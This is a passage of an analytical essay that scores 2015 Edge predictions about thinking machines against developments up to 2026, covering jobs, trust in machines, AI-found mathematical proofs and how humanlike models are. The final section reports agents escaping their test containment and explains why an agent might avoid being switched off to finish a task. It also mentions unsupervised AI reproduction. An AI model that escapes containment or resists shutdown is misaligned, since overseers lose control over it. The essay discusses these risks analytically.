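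In *Human Responsibility For Machines That Think* (2015), Margaret Levi, a political scientist at Stanford, thought that a guaranteed basic income could support people who lost their jobs. But she thought it left open how a society should distribute its wealth and govern itself, and what people should do with the time they used to spend at work. The scientist and investor Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed progressive "intelligence taxes". His example was finance, where trading programs already dealt mostly with one another in less than half a second, too fast for humans to take part. He feared that the rest of the economy might split in the same way.

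Harris's forecast depends on a machine that does not exist yet, so it is still open. Levi mainly raised questions and Wissner-Gross made a proposal, so neither can be scored. Their concern would have to be checked against the shares of national income that go to wages and profits rather than employment figures, because a country could keep everyone in work while most of the gains from AI went to shareholders.

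The choice Levi described is now a practical one. In an essay summarised by Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argued that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. That would answer Levi's question about people's time better than a basic income would, provided the jobs are worth doing.

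### Giving machines too much authority

In *The Singularity* (2015), Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, dismissed the fear of a machine takeover as something like an urban legend. He worried instead about "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Each step toward this makes sense at the time. Nobody does long sums by hand when a calculator is faster, and a satellite navigator tracks a driver's position better than the driver can. If a diagnostic program proves more accurate than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

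Dennett saw nothing wrong with this on two conditions. The first was that people not overestimate how much the machines understand, as users of the simple chatbot Eliza did decades ago, and so trust them with tasks they were never designed for. The second was that people keep up their own skills, so that they are not helpless when the machines stop working.

Other contributors gave reasons for each condition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015), in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, described a program that had learned from millions of small consumer loans which ones to grant. It does this better than people, but it may fail badly on a few thousand complicated business loans, and because nobody can follow its reasoning, nobody can easily tell when it is working on cases it handles poorly. Markoff (2015), in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, recalled the Romans who lost the ability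 to think independently after letting Greek slaves think for them. He also cited growing evidence that relying on GPS weakens spatial memory.

The economist Richard Thaler had the opposite complaint, that people trust machines too little. Simple statistical models outperform experts at almost any routine decision, yet employers still choose staff by interview, which hardly predicts how well someone will do the job. A 2006 paper by the economist David Romer showed that American football teams punt far too often on fourth down, and Thaler reported that coaches had not changed their habits since.

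Thaler and Dennett can both be right, because Thaler was discussing tasks on which researchers had compared the models with people, and Dennett was afraid of what happens outside those tasks. It is hard to know where those tasks end. Dennett's word "clueless" fits the software of 2015 better than it fits systems that prove new theorems, but people can also give a capable machine more authority than it deserves. His warning cannot be scored because he did not say what would count as too much authority.

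### People who think like machines

In *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines*, the physicist Haim Harari (2015) observed that the gap between human and machine thinking can narrow from either side, and he believed that much of the narrowing came from people thinking more like machines. They applied rules with strict logic even when the premises were false or the result was absurd. One of his examples was a school text in which someone had converted a mountain view of "approximately 100 miles" to "approximately 160.934 km". He also blamed haste, arguing that a clever person who reaches a conclusion from one line of text, between dozens of emails, does no better than a mediocre machine that first examines a lot of relevant information.

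Since then, machines have changed more obviously than people have. A chatbot today would probably write "about 160 km", so it is no longer very accurate to describe AI as strictly logical and lacking common sense. Harari's claim about people cannot be checked, because neither he nor anyone else has provided a measure of how mechanically a society thinks.

### Evidence from classrooms and companions

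Research on education bears on Dennett's second condition, that people keep their skills. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, which found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This is roughly what Dennett would have expected, since students who hand over the work get less practice. But the review is about whether students acquire skills, so it cannot show whether experienced professionals, such as doctors, lose the skills they have. Nor do its results on learning show whether students' thinking has become more rigid, which was Harari's concern.

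In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Asking for advice does not show that people have stopped checking it, which was Dennett's fear. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot establish whether AI made them lonely or lonely people were more likely to seek it out. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them AI has not replaced human company.

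Two of the essays anticipated such companions. Obrist described how the poet Etel Adnan, then almost 90, saw a picture of a life-sized robot and at once imagined a lonely old person falling in love with it. Rolf Dobelli wrote that AI agents might serve as psychotherapists, "and maybe even virtual spouses and children", within a couple of decades, or by about 2035. His idea seems less far-fetched than it did in 2015, since a third of the young people Gallup surveyed already use AI as a companion.

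## Whether thinking machines would be alien minds or tools

The essayists also disagreed about what kind of thing a thinking machine would be. Kevin Kelly, one of the three people who helped Brockman choose his questions, expected something very strange. Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, argued that the most important thing about such machines is that they "will think different". He made five claims that need separate verdicts:

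- Human thinking is only one species of thinking. We call it general-purpose because it solves more kinds of problems than other minds we have met, but it fills a small corner of what is possible.
- The most important machines will think what people cannot think at all. Thinking our thoughts faster or better matters less.
- Quantum gravity, dark energy and dark matter will probably need minds other than ours.
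- People will find it hard to accept an alien intelligence's answers. Kelly saw a sign of this in the unease over mathematical proofs done by computer.
- It is almost 100% certain that people will make an alien intelligence within 200 years.

Kelly took his examples from the AI of 2014. Facebook could build a program to pick one face out of some three billion, which no brain could do, and self-driving cars would be free of "our easily distracted minds". If such programs count as alien, his forecast for the next 200 years was already true when he made it. The forecast is more significant if he meant a machine that would unsettle people as much as contact with extraterrestrials, a comparison he made himself. In that case, it has until 2215 to come true.

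Kelly's claim that human thinking is not general is harder to test, and it cannot be scored without an agreed measure of generality. In the Voices in AI interview *A Conversation with Kevin Kelly*, he compared a general-purpose intelligence to a general-purpose organism, which he said cannot exist because every design gives up one thing to gain another. The usual objection is that a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can carry out any computation that a machine can. Kelly replied that nobody has unlimited time, and that with finite resources the kind of brain determines the kind of mind. He made a stronger claim in 2017 on his blog, The Technium, where he wrote that "smarter than humans" was a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. That goes too far, since a machine that did better on every dimension would be smarter however one weighed them.

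### Tools, designs and evolved purposes

Norvig thought the question of whether machines think was mostly about words. He borrowed the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's comparison to whether submarines swim. They do in Russian but not in English, and this makes no difference to what a submarine can do. Norvig saw computers as "tools of our design" that fill niches in social systems people also designed. He accepted that a program that learns can make new and less predictable mistakes, and that one acting alone can make errors a person would have caught. But he noted that traffic lights also act alone, and that people accepted their errors when the lights replaced policemen.

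He also doubted that intelligence is an all-purpose power. He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. In that hour, the faster mind would have done a thousand hours of thinking, or about six months of full-time work, and many people have spent far longer on the problem.

Others supported the tool view by describing what machines lack. The writer Nicholas Carr, whose answer appeared on his blog, Rough Type (2015), thought much of AI's power came from its "very mindlessness" and expected machines to keep doing what their programmers told them to do. The engineer Bart Kosko wrote in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers* (2015), "Machines don't think. They approximate functions." Neural networks do approximate functions, but a brain also turns inputs into outputs,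 so the description alone cannot show that brains think and neural networks do not.

S. Abbas Raza, the founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, argued in Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* that people would choose what an AI "wants", however it was built. He wrote that people use their abilities to serve values that evolution gave them, above all the need to survive and reproduce. A machine could acquire desires of its own only through reproduction, variation and natural selection over a very long time. Raza saw two ways to build an AI. Engineers could join together programs for separate tasks, but they would then have to supply its values themselves. Or they could copy the brain, but the brain's emotions are tuned to a human body, and a machine needs very different things to survive. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) similarly wrote in *Machines That Can Think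 Will Do More Good Than Harm* that computers don't mind being switched off, because self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce.

By contrast, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2015) predicted in *I Think, Therefore AI* that thinking machines would think for themselves and be "ambitious, hungry for power".

In *"Designed Intelligence" (DI)*, the physicist Paul Davies (2015) accepted that people would design these minds, at least at first, but he did not expect them to resemble tools. He wanted to drop the word "artificial" because engineers would "very soon" grow neural circuits from genetically modified cells. The designed minds would then take over the designing. They would be linked so completely that individual selves would disappear, and they would think so differently from us that most of the usual questions about AI would no longer apply. Kelly also expected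 minds to help design stranger minds, but he imagined many species of them rather than Davies's single merged mind. The leading systems of 2026 still run on silicon chips, which contradicts Davies's forecast about living circuits on any ordinary reading of "very soon", but the rest of his forecast is still open.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, took a position between Kelly's and Norvig's. In *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, McCorduck (2015) wrote, "We've developed a new mind, to live side by side with ours." She imagined one future in which a machine would be like Jeeves, P. G. Wodehouse's valet, who serves his master despite being much cleverer. Her model was chess, where programs found moves that people would not and taught grandmasters new tricks, and where teams of people and machines were thought to play best. She left open whether such teams would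 last or were only a stage.

### Three results in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test Kelly, because he mentioned computer proofs himself and because a proof can be checked whatever produced it.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents showed that their solutions can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. The search took about 88 hours, and translating the proof into the programming language Lean and checking it took another 17, according to OpenAI's account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

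In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, with up to three variables in each condition, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods need fewer, but the hypothesis said that there is a limit:

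Steps needed in the worst case ≥ 2^(cn), for some fixed c > 0

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The title means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If it grew like the square root of *n*, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still too many for any computer. The larger question of whether P equals NP remains open.

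This result also bears on Norvig's argument, which cited complexity theory to show that many problems can't be solved by any amount of intelligence. 3-SAT has turned out to be easier than most experts believed. His general point still holds, because mathematicians have proved without any such hypothesis that some problems need exponential time, such as finding the winner from a given position in chess on an ever larger board.

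In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Under the theorem, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

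### Believing a proof and understanding it

When Kelly wrote, the standard example of the unease he described was the four-colour theorem. Its 1976 proof used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and mathematicians had to trust a program they could not easily verify. The proof assistant Lean removes most of this difficulty because a small, well-tested program checks that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines and the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, but the statement is much shorter than the proof.

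As a result, mathematicians accepted the Navier–Stokes proof quickly, but they have been much slower to understand it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said two weeks after the announcement that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the 166-page paper did not show which parts were important and which were routine, but he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

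They complained about the writing, and the later results were easier to understand. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the quantum conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had gone through that proof and understood it.

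In September, twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. But they were objecting to how the companies behaved, and a rival group of people could have provoked much the same anger. So in mathematics, events have contradicted Kelly's claim that machines' answers would be hard to accept. The question remains open in fields such as medicine and economics, where no program can check an answer line by line.

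### Beyond human thought or only human speed

If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. NPR put their output at around 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. That is about 41 tokens per second for each agent, several times faster than most people read. Reading it all at an ordinary pace, without sleep, would take one person more than 700 years.

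These figures suggest that the result depended largely on speed and numbers. People were also close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on it for almost a year and made a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI learned of their approach, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on Claude and OpenAI's Codex, so their progress doesn't clearly show what people could do alone.

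The Exponential Time Hypothesis gives Kelly a better example, since it had gone unrefuted for about 25 years and most experts expected it to be true. People might not have found the refutation for a long time, but those who simplified it within days could clearly understand it. Finding an idea is a different ability from following it, and so far AI has surpassed people only in finding ideas. Kelly's essay set speed aside, so he cannot argue that a thought that takes 440 years is out of reach for anyone with a normal lifespan. His claim about thoughts that people cannot have is still open.

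The same is true of his claim about physics. Nobody has solved quantum gravity or explained dark matter, with or without AI, and both problems may need new observations as much as new ideas.

### How humanlike the models are

Kelly expected machines to think differently from humans, partly because their makers would want them to. But companies trained their most successful models on human writing, and these models are less strange than his essay suggested.

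In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues tested how closely such a model can follow human behaviour. They further trained an existing language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. The model then predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data better than psychologists' specialised models did, and it kept some of this ability when the researchers changed the task. This shows that a language model can reproduce human judgements, including poor ones, but not that it produces them in the way people do.

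Ordinary chatbots also share some human errors, but not to the same degree. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several models and 285 Americans. People tend to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing, and the models showed this bias more strongly. In a second study, most models, unlike the human participants, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers traced the biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

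To see how a model reaches its answers, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced which others, then altered some of them to check (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to at school. This mistake is not especially alien, since people are also often wrong about how they reached an answer. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it picked a possible rhyme before starting the second line, as a human poet might. The evidence is limited because the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

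Models have an odd mix of abilities. A person who could prove new theorems but not learn the routines of an office would be very unusual. Kelly wrote in The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) that models already far exceed people in reasoning from books, but have a poor sense of the physical world and do not learn from being corrected. A model may repeat its mistake in the next conversation, while a new employee with much less knowledge gets better each day.

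Kelly's forecast that "They will think different" cannot be scored, because he did not say how different. Language models differ from people in their mechanisms and in which tasks are easy for them, but much less in what they write.

### What Kelly says now

Kelly still expects many kinds of minds. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, published on The Technium in September 2025, he compared intelligence to a chemical compound and predicted that engineers would combine its elements into thousands of types of mind. In October 2026, according to RSS Parrot's feed of his posts, *The Technium*, he thought AI was more likely to be mostly invisible than to be "one huge AI in the sky".

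Kelly has changed his account of where machine intelligence comes from. The Technium's *Why Are LLMs Smart?* attributes it to human writing. Kelly argued that essays and scientific papers contain their writers' reasoning, and that a model picks up some of that reasoning by learning the patterns of enough such texts. He thinks models still lack intuition, continuous learning and "disruptive insight", but the mathematics of that autumn makes it harder to defend the claim that they lack disruptive insight.

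After about ten hours of conversation with Claude in 2026, he described most of what he heard as a reflection from "the world's largest, deepest mirror", but in The Technium's *The Emergent Self Loop* he also reported "an alien self". In the earlier interview he had predicted that AIs would be "alien funny", with humour unlike ours. He now found Claude witty, and explained that it had read the best human writers and could imitate their tricks. In The Technium's *Conscious or Not* (2026) he also credited AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a sliver of "molecular consciousness", a claim that no observation could settle.

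### Agents and their goals

An ordinary tool does nothing until someone uses it, and Norvig's traffic lights follow rules that engineers have set. An AI agent can receive a goal, make a plan, notice that the plan has failed and try another. The internal Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis found the core algorithm with no human input. People still chose the problem, supplied the computers and decided what to do with the answer, so Norvig could reasonably still call such systems tools. The word "tool" is too broad for his view to be tested against events. The phrase "of our design" fits less well, because engineers designed the training but nobody wrote the reasoning it produced.

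Carr claimed more firmly that machines would continue to do what their programmers told them. AI companies have since disclosed that, during tests, some of their agents acted outside the environments meant to contain them. These incidents contradict Carr's claim, even if agents usually follow instructions.

It also exposes a gap in the argument from evolution. An agent can take steps that nobody wanted because they help it reach a goal it was given, even if Raza and Pagel are right that a machine has no inborn wish to survive. For example, an agent told to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. Norvig saw part of this in 2015, when he warned that describing the wrong desires to a system produces the wrong results.

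Language models also fit neither of Raza's two routes, which were to write a mind's abilities module by module or to copy a brain. Engineers trained them on text by people whose motives evolution had shaped, so a model can imitate a wish to survive without having evolved one. Events have contradicted Raza's claim that it would be easy to give an AI basic imperatives it could not change, like a fuller version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Anthropic has instead written a long "constitution" to teach Claude values because, as Kelly reported, it found that rules alone fail in too many real cases. We cannot score the claim that only evolution can give a creature purposes "of its own", since nobody has a test for whose purposes they are.

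Evolution could still matter later. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, distinguishes breeding under human control from natural selection. Developers who choose which AIs to keep can favour docile ones, as farmers did with animals, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. The paper concludes that AIs that reproduced without supervision could pose a grave danger. By Raza's own argument, those AIs would be expected to have purposes of their own.
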